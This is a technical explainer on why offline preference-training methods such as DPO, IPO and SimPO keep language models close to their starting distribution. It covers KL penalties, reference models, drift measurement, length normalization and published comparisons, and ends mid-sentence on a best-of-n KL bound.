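# What keeps offline preference-trained models close to their starting distribution

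## What does it mean for a preference-trained model to stay close to where it started?

Offline preference training adjusts a language model using a stored set of comparisons, each recording that one response to a prompt was better than another. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. Training shifts these probabilities towards responses like the preferred ones. The best-known offline method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), dates from May 2023. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used DPO or a variant of it.

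Older methods that learn from the same kind of data include an explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model. Many offline methods have no such penalty, but their models often stay fairly close anyway. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) introduced a loss that does not include the starting model, and still measured a divergence from it that they called "reasonably small". Explaining such a result requires an exact definition of "close", which comes from the older methods.

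### From demonstrations to comparisons

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) give a simple example of the classical sequence in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They took models already trained to predict the next token in a large body of text and trained them further on short human-written summaries of Reddit posts, raising the probability of each summary. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, and it produces the starting model. This model imitates its examples, including the poor ones, and its loss does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym.

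Comparisons supply that missing judgement. The team showed people pairs of summaries of the same post, asked which was better, and released a dataset of 64,832 such choices. (Lambert notes that in most popular datasets today a strong language model does the judging.)

To turn choices into numbers, the field mostly relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y) and sets

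P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-reward response an 88% chance. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt changes no prediction. The model cannot represent circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, although human preferences do contain such cycles, as the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a reward model, a network that outputs one number per response, to predict their labelers' choices.

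### The penalized objective and its solution

The classical method then trains the policy, meaning the model under training, by reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (usually Proximal Policy Optimization, PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective to maximize is

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with y sampled from the policy π. The reference model π_ref is a frozen model, usually a copy of the starting model. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of how much more likely the policy makes them than the reference does:

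KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ].

The KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence.

This problem has an exact solution,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, put π* back into the objective. For a single prompt it becomes β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first part does not depend on the policy, and the second is at its best, zero, when π equals π*.

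Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 0 and 0.

| β | First response | Second | Third | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| towards 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 |

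At β = 1, moving all the probability to the first response would give a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.69, for a net of 0.31. This is less than the 0.50 from not training at all, and the optimum nets 0.62. The second and third responses have equal rewards, so they keep their original ratio of three to two however small β becomes. A response with a reference probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its reward.

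Without a penalty, the model collapses onto the single best response, as the bottom row shows. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. In their reading, the reference model is a prior, the factor exp(r/β) is evidence, and the solution with the penalty is the updated belief, which keeps the prior's variety among responses with equal reward.

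The more practical reason for staying close is that rewards contain errors. Stiennon and colleagues wanted their policy to avoid outputs too different from those the reward model had seen in training, because its scores for unfamiliar text are unreliable. Earlier, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of short text continuations and also relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They wrote that optimizing their sentiment reward without the penalty would lead to incoherent continuations.

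Staying close to the starting model is not a goal in itself, because a policy at zero KL is still the starting model and has learned nothing. On their sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues found that a policy allowed to move further earned higher reward but wrote less natural text. Korbak and colleagues write that staying close almost always means giving up some reward. True quality tends to rise with KL at first and fall later. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) traces this pattern through work on both reward models and direct methods. A low KL is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the model gained.

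### From the penalty to the DPO loss

DPO uses the same solution backwards. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the Z term is the same in both, so it cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) then puts the policy under training, π, in the place of π*. Write w for the preferred response, l for the rejected one, and leave out the prompt. Maximizing the likelihood of the recorded choices means minimizing

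−log σ( β · [ log( π(w) / π_ref(w) ) − log( π(l) / π_ref(l) ) ] ),

averaged over the stored pairs. The method needs no separate reward model, and the policy never has to write anything during training.

The bracketed term is the margin, which is the first response's change in log-probability from the reference model minus the second's. At the first step, the policy and the reference model are the same, so the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. At the β = 1 solution in the table, the first response has gained 0.38 in log-probability and the second has lost 0.62, so the margin is exactly 1, the difference between their rewards.

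People describe DPO as optimizing the KL-penalized objective because of this derivation. The description is right for the ideal end point, but Raheja and Pochhi observe that the KL constraint in DPO holds only at that optimal solution and does not restrain the training steps before it. The loss also contains just two stored responses per prompt, whereas the original penalty averaged over everything the policy was likely to write.

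### Three meanings of "no KL term"

In DPO, the penalty becomes a ratio inside the loss. The reference model still has to be run, or its log-probabilities stored in advance. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses the same margin but pulls it towards a fixed value instead of pushing it ever higher.

A second group of losses uses no reference model. The table gives these losses as Meng and colleagues restate them, and includes DPO and IPO for comparison. In the table, n is the length of a response in tokens.

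| Method | Loss for one pair | Reference model | Supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ( β log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l)/π_ref(l)] ) | yes | no |
| IPO | ( log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − log[π(l)/π_ref(l)] − 1/(2τ) )² | yes | no |
| SimPO | −log σ( (β/n_w) log π(w) − (β/n_l) log π(l) − γ ) | no | no |
| CPO | −log σ( β log π(w) − β log π(l) ) − λ log π(w) | no | yes |
| SLiC-HF | max( 0, δ − log π(w) + log π(l) ) − λ log π(w) | no | yes |
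| RRHF | max( 0, −(1/n_w) log π(w) + (1/n_l) log π(l) ) − λ log π(w) | no | yes |
| ORPO | −log p(w) − λ log σ( log-odds of p(w) − log-odds of p(l) ), where p is the per-token average probability | no | yes |

The five reference-free methods are SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization), ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization), and two older ranking losses, SLiC-HF (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) and RRHF. All except SimPO add a supervised term that directly raises the likelihood of the preferred response. SimPO is therefore the clearest case for studying what else limits drift.

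A method's name doesn't reliably show whether its loss uses a reference model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, write the SLiC loss with a reference ratio, so a result for "SLiC" may come from a loss with or without a reference model. The symbol β also varies in meaning. In DPO it multiplies a log-ratio summed over the whole response, while in SimPO it multiplies the average log-probability per token. Meng and colleagues recommend values of 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO, which for a 300-token response comes to less than 0.01 per unit of total log-probability. Increasing β in SimPO also can't pull the model towards a reference model, because the formula doesn't contain one.

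The third meaning concerns training in rounds. Some methods replace the reference model in each round with the policy from the round before. The formula may still contain an explicit KL term, but it penalizes only the change made in the current round. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which made this replacement in a PPO-based method, notes that it effectively weakens the regularization.

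Suppose the three-response example is trained for four rounds at β = 1 with the same rewards, and the reference is reset each round. The factor exp(r/β) is then applied four times, so the final policy is the same as the solution for β = 0.25, with probability 0.98 on the first response. The KL values for the four rounds are 0.11, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.01, which add up to 0.22, but the final policy's KL from the original model is 0.60.

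### How to measure drift

KL divergence is not symmetric, and Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) set out its two directions in *The Importance of Online Data*. Reverse KL, which the classical objective uses, averages over responses from the policy. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over responses from the reference model. In the example at β = 0.25, reverse KL is 0.60 and forward KL is about 1.3.

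Either direction of KL can be small while the other is infinite. A policy that drops everything except the first response has a reverse KL of only 0.69, but its forward KL is infinite. If a policy instead moves 1% of its probability to a fourth response that the reference model would never write, and scales the others down evenly, forward KL is 0.01 and reverse KL is infinite. A real language model almost never gives a probability of exactly zero, so "infinite" in practice means very large. Forward KL can therefore stay small even when a drifting model produces strange new outputs, which are a central concern with drift. Song and colleagues prove that policies from offline methods can have infinite reverse KL when the stored data cover only part of the possible responses.

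Measuring reverse KL requires fresh samples from the policy, which offline training doesn't produce, so researchers often use stored text instead. Meng and colleagues measured the divergence on preferred responses from a held-out set. Rafailov and colleagues reported ordinary KL figures, and also approximated forward KL by averaging the log-ratio over held-out preferred responses and flipping its sign. They argue that preferred responses can stand in for the reference model's own samples because that model has usually had supervised fine-tuning on them.

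How closely the average log-ratio on stored responses approximates the KL divergence depends on the data. If the stored preferred response in the example is always the first one, the average log-ratio at β = 1 is 0.38, more than three times the reverse KL of 0.11. Flipping the sign gives −0.38, but a KL divergence can't be negative. An average over preferred responses measures how the model's probabilities for those responses changed, which may be a very poor guide to what the model now writes.

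Measured drift also depends on response length. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how implementations apply the penalty at each token, although the reward arrives only once, at the end. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports the sum over the whole response. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats on 24-token continuations, or a third of a nat per token. At the same rate, a 400-token chat answer would total about 133 nats. A model that learns to write longer answers can therefore raise its per-response figure even if its drift per token stays the same.

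Nobody can compute the exact KL divergence between two language models, because the sum runs over every possible string. The usual estimate samples some responses and averages their log-ratios. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, explain that this estimate is right on average but noisy, and that it can be negative. A popular correction by Schulman prevents negative values, but its variance can be unbounded. They instead compute the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at each token of a sampled response and add these up. The variance of this estimate is never higher than that of the usual one, and it requires no extra computation.

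Published figures are hard to compare because papers report different quantities. One paper gives reverse KL per response, another gives a log-ratio on the preferred responses in the dataset, and Rafailov and colleagues plot win rates against the square root of KL, so a 4 on their axis means 16 nats. The starting point varies too. In some of their experiments, Meng and colleagues began from publicly released instruction-tuned models and could not tell whether these had already gone through preference training, so a model that hasn't moved from that starting point may still be some distance from a purely supervised one.

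Comparing β values doesn't reliably show which model has stayed closer to its starting point either. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. For some experiments, they replaced the fixed β with a controller that adjusted it by up to 2% per update to hold the policy at a chosen KL value.

KL is hard to compare across training methods even when it is recorded consistently. According to Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), PPO moves much further in KL than best-of-n sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, advises against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms. Some changes to a policy add KL without affecting the reward, and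 a small, well-targeted change can transform behaviour while adding very little KL.

For example, a model could be unchanged on 99 out of 100 prompts but, on the remaining one, always give an answer that had a probability of 1% under the starting model. The KL is 4.6 nats on that prompt and 0.046 nats averaged over all the prompts, which is less than half the drift of the mild β = 1 update in the three-response example.

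## What does the reference model contribute, and what happens without it?

In the DPO loss, the reference model supplies one number for each stored pair: log( π_ref(w) / π_ref(l) ), which is positive if the preferred response was already the more likely of the two. This number stays the same throughout training. Call it Δ_ref, and write Δ for the same quantity under the policy. The margin is then Δ − Δ_ref, and each pair changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

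β · σ( −β(Δ − Δ_ref) ) · ∇Δ,

where ∇Δ is the direction in which Δ rises fastest. Without a reference model this becomes β · σ( −βΔ ) · ∇Δ, as Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*. The direction is the same, and only the weight in front of it differs.

In DPO the factor σ(…) starts at 0.5 for every pair, because every margin starts at zero, and it shrinks as the margin grows. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.12 at a margin of 20 nats and to 0.007 at 50 nats. With β = 0.01, it reaches the same values at 200 and 500 nats. The factor never becomes negative, so a pair on its own never pulls the policy back towards the reference model, and its influence only shrinks as the policy moves away.

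### When one response always wins

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this fading has no natural end point. If people always prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce that 100% win rate only with an infinite reward gap. The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective then gives the losing response zero probability, however large β is. The loss leads to the same result because −log σ(βm) keeps falling as the margin m grows, so no finite margin minimizes it.

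If people prefer the better response only 80% of the time, and the dataset records both outcomes in that proportion, the DPO loss is lowest where σ(βm) = 0.8. The margin m is then 1.39/β, which is 14 nats for β = 0.1 and 1.4 nats for β = 1. In this case, β controls the distance from the reference model, as expected from the derivation of DPO.

But preference datasets rarely contain the same pair twice. The version of UltraFeedback that many of these experiments use has about 64,000 instructions, each with one preferred and one rejected response. With a single judgement, the observed win rate is always 100%, whatever the true rate. If the true rate is 80%, even three judgements would all favour the better response about half the time. So in these datasets, β usually has no effect on the optimum.

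Azar and colleagues argue that the classical method is less exposed to this problem. In practice, reward models underfit such data, partly because they are regularized in training, so their rewards stay finite and the KL penalty can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

The alternative, IPO, uses as its reward the probability that a response beats one drawn at random from the distribution that generated the stored data, so the reward can't become infinite. This leads to the squared loss (m − 1/(2τ))², where m is the margin and τ plays the role of β. With τ = 0.1, the target margin is 5 nats, which multiplies the reference model's odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by about 148. A margin above the target increases the loss, so IPO pulls back a policy that has overshot.

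The difference is easy to see with two responses that start at 50% each, if the first one always wins:

| Strength of the penalty (β or τ) | First response at the DPO optimum | First response at the IPO optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Azar and colleagues also trained small policies over three responses, using three recorded comparisons in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. After 18,000 steps, DPO had moved all the probability to A at every setting of τ, while IPO stayed near the uniform starting point when τ was large. They warn that with language models, it will be more common for a response to lose its only recorded comparison. DPO then moves that response's probability to zero, although one loss is very little evidence.

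All their experiments were toy problems of this size, and 18,000 steps on three comparisons repeats each comparison far more often than language model training does. They mention early stopping as a standard remedy.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that both IPO and DPO limit the ratio between two stored responses but not the distance of either one from the reference model. An example in the appendix to Azar and colleagues' IPO paper illustrates this. Three responses have equal reference probabilities, and the dataset compares only the first two. If the first always wins and τ is 0.5, any policy that makes the first response e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the second is optimal. One such policy leaves the third response at one third and has a KL divergence of 0.07 nats from the reference. Another, with the same loss, gives the third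 response 99% of the probability and has a KL divergence of 1.04 nats. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) finds the same gap in DPO, because on sampled pairs the regularizing part of the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) also objects that IPO sets the same target for every pair. Two answers of nearly equal quality end up as far apart as a good answer and a terrible one, so IPO exaggerates small differences and suppresses large ones.

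IPO's finite target hasn't led to better models either. Meng and colleagues compared methods on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with its own. On their main measure, a win rate corrected for the judge's tendency to favor long answers, IPO scored lower than DPO in all four of their setups, for example 11.8% against 15.1% on Mistral-7B Base. But a win rate doesn't measure drift, and a model can score badly because it moved too little from its starting distribution.

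### A penalty on stored pairs

DPO does contain something like a penalty in the early part of training. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, wrote DPO, IPO and SLiC (without its supervised term) as members of one family of losses, f(βm), each with its own convex function f. For small margins, any smooth member of the family is approximately

f(0) + f′(0) · β · E[m] + ½ · f″(0) · β² · E[m²],

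where E averages over the stored pairs. For DPO this works out as

log 2 − (β/2) · E[m] + (β²/8) · E[m²].

The middle term rewards a larger margin, and the last term penalizes its square. The expansion is exact for IPO because its loss is quadratic. Matching the coefficients shows that DPO with a given β at first behaves like IPO with half that β in this notation.

The resemblance ends as the margin grows. The approximate DPO loss reaches its minimum at a margin of 2/β, or 20 nats for β = 0.1, but the true DPO loss is still falling there, with the weight at 0.12. Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish losses whose push to widen the margin fades, as in DPO, from those whose push stops at a target (SLiC) or reverses beyond it (IPO). They expect the first kind to behave reasonably in practice because real preferences are almost never unanimous.

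Even where the approximation holds, the squared penalty differs from the KL divergence. Tang and colleagues show that their gradients would match if the penalty were averaged over fresh samples from the policy. Offline training averages it over stored responses, so the loss doesn't measure how the policy changes on responses outside the dataset. In a toy example with Gaussian mixtures, they found that the penalty could have a minimum far from the reference distribution, so reducing it doesn't always reduce the KL divergence.

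Tang and colleagues then tracked the squared penalty and the KL while training a model on Stiennon and colleagues' summarization data. With large β, the penalty stayed small and the KL roughly followed it. With small β, the penalty grew quickly and the KL followed it much less closely. Where the two moved together more closely, the KL ranged from about 0.3 to 32 nats and the penalty from about 0.03 to 3. Tang and colleagues read this as a warning that small changes in the penalty can come with much larger changes in KL. That is right in absolute terms, although both quantities grew by a factor of about 100.

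The same experiments test the IPO argument more fairly than the toy problems do. At large β, the squared losses kept the median KL lower than DPO did, but at small β the choice of loss made little difference to KL. Across all settings, the losses reached similar peak quality, as judged by an 11-billion-parameter preference model, at similar KL. Azar and colleagues' result is correct, but it describes the optimum, and these runs stopped well short of it. In these runs, the value of β and the length of training mattered more than whether the loss had a finite target.

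### Removing the reference model

The simplest loss without a reference model is −log σ( β log π(w) − β log π(l) ). In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) prove that it corresponds to a different classical objective, in which a bonus for entropy (the spread of the policy's probabilities) replaces the KL penalty. This is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference model, which gives every string the same probability. With a very large β, the ideal policy would therefore produce random tokens. The objective does not favour the starting model over any other.

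SimPO adds two things to this loss. Write a(y) for the average log-probability per token, log π(y) / n. The SimPO loss is

−log σ( β · [ a(w) − a(l) ] − γ ),

where γ is a positive constant called the target margin. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), who extend the entropy derivation to SimPO in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, stress that neither the per-token average nor γ follows from it. Both are practical additions.

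Training continues to widen the gap between two responses after it reaches the target margin, whereas IPO stops at its target. Meng and colleagues recommend values of γ between 0.5 and 1.5. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the weight on a pair is 0.73 when both responses have the same average log-probability. It is still 0.5 when the gap reaches the target of half a nat per token, and it falls to 0.12 only at 1.5 nats per token. A larger γ raises the weight at every gap. Meng and colleagues found that as γ increased, the average log-likelihood of preferred responses fell, while win rates first rose and then fell.

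Since nothing in SimPO's loss refers to the starting model, the SimPO paper offers three explanations for its low KL: a small learning rate, a preference dataset that covers many domains and tasks, and large language models' general ability to learn from new data without forgetting. These are plausible, but the KL experiment it cites varies β and none of these three factors. Çağatan and Akgün also doubt that the learning rate is the whole explanation, because one SimPO configuration for Llama 3 uses a higher rate than DPO does.

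In that experiment, which used Mistral-7B Base, a higher β reduced the KL divergence for both methods, especially for DPO at high values of β. A smaller β gave better win rates despite the higher KL divergence. Meng and colleagues suspect that a tight constraint helps little when the reference model is weak. In some other settings, including Llama 3 Instruct, they got better results with a large β of 10.

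SimPO's loss has no reference model, yet a larger β still reduces drift. This is probably because a larger β makes the weight on a pair drop after a smaller gap in log-probability, so the pair stops moving the model sooner. If so, β restrains SimPO without any pull towards the starting model, and part of its effect in DPO may work the same way.

Meng and colleagues measured KL on held-out preferred responses, not on the policy's own text, so their figures might barely change if the policy developed a new behavior that appears in none of those responses, such as repetition at the end of long answers. They saw no collapse with proper tuning, but accept that without explicit regularization a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

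### The length problem

Meng and colleagues also removed SimPO's two additions one at a time. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Mistral-7B Base | Mistral-7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4% | 17.1% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9% | 19.1% |

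Setting the target margin to zero lowers the score by 4.7 points for the Base model and 1.2 for the Instruct model, but both still score above DPO. Replacing the per-token average with the total log-probability lowers the scores by 9.6 and 13.0 points, putting both below DPO. The models trained without length normalization produced long, repetitive text.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison. They also started from a supervised fine-tuned Mistral-7B model, trained it on UltraFeedback and scored the results on AlpacaEval 2. Their loss without a reference model used total log-probability and had no target margin. They also tried an unusual reference model, the starting model run without the prompt, which measures how likely a response is as text in general. The table shows each loss at its best β. Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gives the preferred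 response the higher probability.

| Training | Win rate | Average answer length | Ranking accuracy | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.57% | 205 | 0.435 | – |
| DPO | 16.25% | 359 | 0.605 | 0.01 |
| No reference model | 12.84% | 745 | 0.697 | 100 |
| Reference model that does not see the prompt | 13.63% | 389 | 0.602 | 0.01 |

The model trained without a reference ranked the stored pairs best, but its answers were twice as long as DPO's. Liu and colleagues traced part of the extra length to the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a response. DPO lowered this token's probability more than any other common token's, and training without a reference made its probabilities still more extreme. The token's probabilities also differed more between preferred and rejected responses under DPO than without a reference, which suggests that the DPO model had learned better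 where a good answer should end. They conclude that the reference model helps stabilize behaviour.

SimPO also has no reference model, yet its answers are about as long as DPO's. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meng and colleagues report average lengths of 1,825 for SimPO, 1,837 for DPO and 1,899 for the starting model. Length normalization is the most likely explanation for why SimPO's answers stay close to these lengths without a reference model.

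Suppose two answers have 400 and 300 tokens, both with an average log-probability of −1 per token, so their totals are −400 and −300. If the loss uses totals and no reference model, with β = 0.1, a pair in which the longer answer is preferred has a Δ of −100 and a weight of almost exactly 1. A pair in which the shorter answer is preferred has a Δ of +100 and a weight of 0.00005. The model then learns almost entirely from pairs in which the longer answer is preferred. In DPO, Δ_ref equals Δ at the start, so the two cancel and both pairs begin with a weight of 0.5. In SimPO, the two pairs begin with the same weight as each other because the loss uses averages, which are equal here.

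Measurements by Meng and colleagues fit this account. When SimPO was trained without length normalization, it still gave the rejected response the higher reward in pairs where the preferred response was shorter. On held-out data, the correlation between average log-likelihood and response length was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. The value for full SimPO was close to the starting model's. The reference model therefore corrects part of the length bias, and the per-token average corrects more.

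Liu and colleagues' prompt-blind reference supports the same conclusion. It has no information about which answers suit the prompt, but it still offsets length because longer texts are less likely under it. Answers grew to a length of only 389, compared with 745 without a reference. The win rate with this reference remained below DPO's, so a reference model that uses the prompt seems to contribute more than a correction for length.

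Length normalization probably explains most of the disagreement between the two studies. SimPO with γ = 0 is Liu and colleagues' reference-free loss with length normalization added, and it scored 16.8% in Meng and colleagues' runs, slightly above their DPO. The versions without length normalization, which used total log-probability, scored 11.9% and 12.84%. The comparison isn't exact, because the two teams used different training schedules and Meng and colleagues kept γ when they removed length normalization.

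In Liu and colleagues' reference-free runs, a β of 100 worked best. They suggest that the extra entropy helps to prevent degeneration. Another possible explanation is that training on a pair stops almost as soon as the ranking is right, because at β = 100 the pair's weight is negligible once the preferred response's log-probability is 0.1 nats higher than the other's.

### Can a constant replace the reference model?

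Length normalization may replace one function of the reference model, and SimPO's γ may replace another. β · Δ_ref has the same position in the DPO loss as γ has in the SimPO loss. Çağatan and Akgün measured Δ_ref while training a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters with DPO on the Reddit summarization data, and found that its batch averages stayed within a fairly narrow range. They infer that, in offline training, the reference model may mainly supply a bounded margin, much like SimPO's constant, and do little to constrain the policy's overall distribution.

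Some researchers conclude that a reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent over-optimization in offline training, and that stability depends on how the learning rate, margin and model size interact. They found that online training, in which the policy generates its own training responses, often became unstable without a reference model.

Other work gives good support to the second half of that conclusion. When Liu and colleagues lowered β to 0.005, DPO produced a degenerate model from Tulu 2 7B even though the reference model was still in the loss. They also found that with a small β some tokens became about 22,000 times less likely on average, a drop of 10 nats in the log-probability of a single token. DPO's loss compares the probabilities of whole responses, which does little to prevent such large changes to individual tokens.

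The evidence that a constant can replace the reference is weaker. Çağatan and Akgün plotted batch averages, which vary much less than individual pairs do. Their data consist of short summaries, so differences in length, which make up a large part of Δ_ref, are also small. They ran each experiment once, on one task. Yuan and colleagues looked at individual pairs from UltraFeedback, using reference models based on Llama 3 8B, and found more variation. Even with a reference model that had been trained with SimPO, Δ_ref was negative for about 45% of pairs. SimPO's γ is always positive, so it has the opposite sign from Δ_ref on nearly half of the data.

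DPO gives a pair less weight as the policy improves on the reference model, even if the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. Yuan and colleagues regard this as a fault. Suppose β is 1, the reference model favours the rejected response by 3 nats, and training has cut the policy's preference for it to 1 nat. The policy still ranks the pair wrongly, but its margin relative to the reference is already 2 nats, so the pair's weight has fallen to 0.12. A loss without a reference would still give the pair a weight of 0.73.

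The mechanism that causes this fault also keeps DPO close to its reference on these pairs. Yuan and colleagues fix the fault by setting Δ_ref to zero only where it is negative. They report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on chat benchmarks. A gain of that size suggests that staying close to the reference limits useful learning on many pairs.

### A different model as the reference

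Liu and colleagues replaced the reference model with two stronger models, and the effect depended on the combination of policy and reference model. If the reference model mainly served to keep the policy close to its starting point, replacing it should have hurt performance. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 scores at the best β for each combination.

| Starting model | Before training | Own copy as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
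|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.57% | 16.25% | 20.25% | 15.37% |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50% | 10.46% | 7.85% | 11.17% |

Each starting model did best with a stronger relative as its reference, and Tulu 2 trained with the Mistral reference ended up worse than it began. Liu and colleagues suspect that the two models must be similar enough to be compatible, but two starting models are too few to establish a rule. With the best outside reference, the optimal β rose to 1, compared with 0.01 for Mistral 7B with a copy of itself as the reference. A good reference model seems to add information about which answers are better, in addition to any restraint it provides. That makes DPO's lead over reference-free losses hard to interpret, because a higher win rate could come from either the information or the restraint.

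In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the usual reference model but question what the loss compares. They note that "Hi there" is closer in spelling to "Hit there" but closer in meaning to "Good morning to you." Two models can therefore have similar token probabilities and behave differently. The paper's method adds a penalty on differences between the internal representations of the policy and the reference model, and it improved AlpacaEval 2 results across several models. If the researchers are right, even an accurate KL figure measures only part of what practitioners want a reference model to preserve.

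### Comparisons under equal tuning

Many reported differences between these losses depend on how carefully researchers tuned each one. ORPO, which has no reference model, once appeared to beat DPO because it outscored Zephyr, a DPO model trained with β = 0.1. Liu and colleagues retrained Zephyr's starting model with β = 0.01, and it scored 16.25%, above ORPO's 14.7% in a comparable setting.

The most thorough comparison comes from Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They compared eight losses using the same two stages, supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training, and searched at least six values of β and four learning rates. To fit ORPO into this setup, they removed the supervised term from its loss and added a β. Their main experiments used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on summarization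 and chat, and they repeated the chat experiments with Mistral 7B.

After tuning, every method performed about as well as DPO or worse. Using a score with a reference model instead of ORPO's odds-based score made little difference. Performance depended more on whether the loss compared the two responses with each other, as DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO all do, or scored each response separately.

This conflicts with Meng and colleagues, who also tuned their baselines and still found SimPO ahead of DPO by 6.4 points on Mistral-7B Base. A poor choice of β for DPO probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Liu and colleagues started from a very similar model and, with a copy of that model as the reference, their best β gave DPO 16.25%, compared with SimPO's 21.5%. Both results indicate that a loss without a reference model can match DPO on quality if it handles length in some other way.

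*RankAlign* (2025) provides a smaller controlled test from outside preference training. It trains a model so that the answers it is likely to produce are also the ones it rates as correct, using a ranking loss similar to DPO's but without the reference. Adding reference terms to that loss had a neutral to negative effect on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The training was meant to change how the model ranks answers in absolute terms, so a comparison with its old ranking was less useful.

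Most of these comparisons concern quality, and models of equal quality may have drifted by different amounts. The comparisons also hold much of the training setup constant. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' main comparison, every loss started from the same supervised model, used the same stored pairs and ran at a learning rate of one millionth or less. If those conditions limited drift, they did so for losses both with and without a reference model.

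## Does a fixed pool of responses limit how far the model can move?

Every loss in Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison trained on the same candidate pool, a fixed set of stored responses. This could restrain a model by itself, because a model that never trains on its own new outputs can't discover and reinforce an odd response that scores well. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, gave a related reason for leaving the KL penalty out of their ranking method. PPO keeps generating responses from a changing policy, whereas RRHF collects all its responses before training starts. How much a fixed pool restrains the model depends largely on whether the loss only raises the probability of good responses or also lowers the probability of bad ones.

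### Imitating the best stored response

In the simplest offline method, the starting model writes n responses to each prompt, a reward model picks the best one, and training raises the likelihood of that response. The ideal result is a model that behaves like best-of-n sampling but only has to write one response. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the starting model is at most

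ln n − (n − 1)/n,

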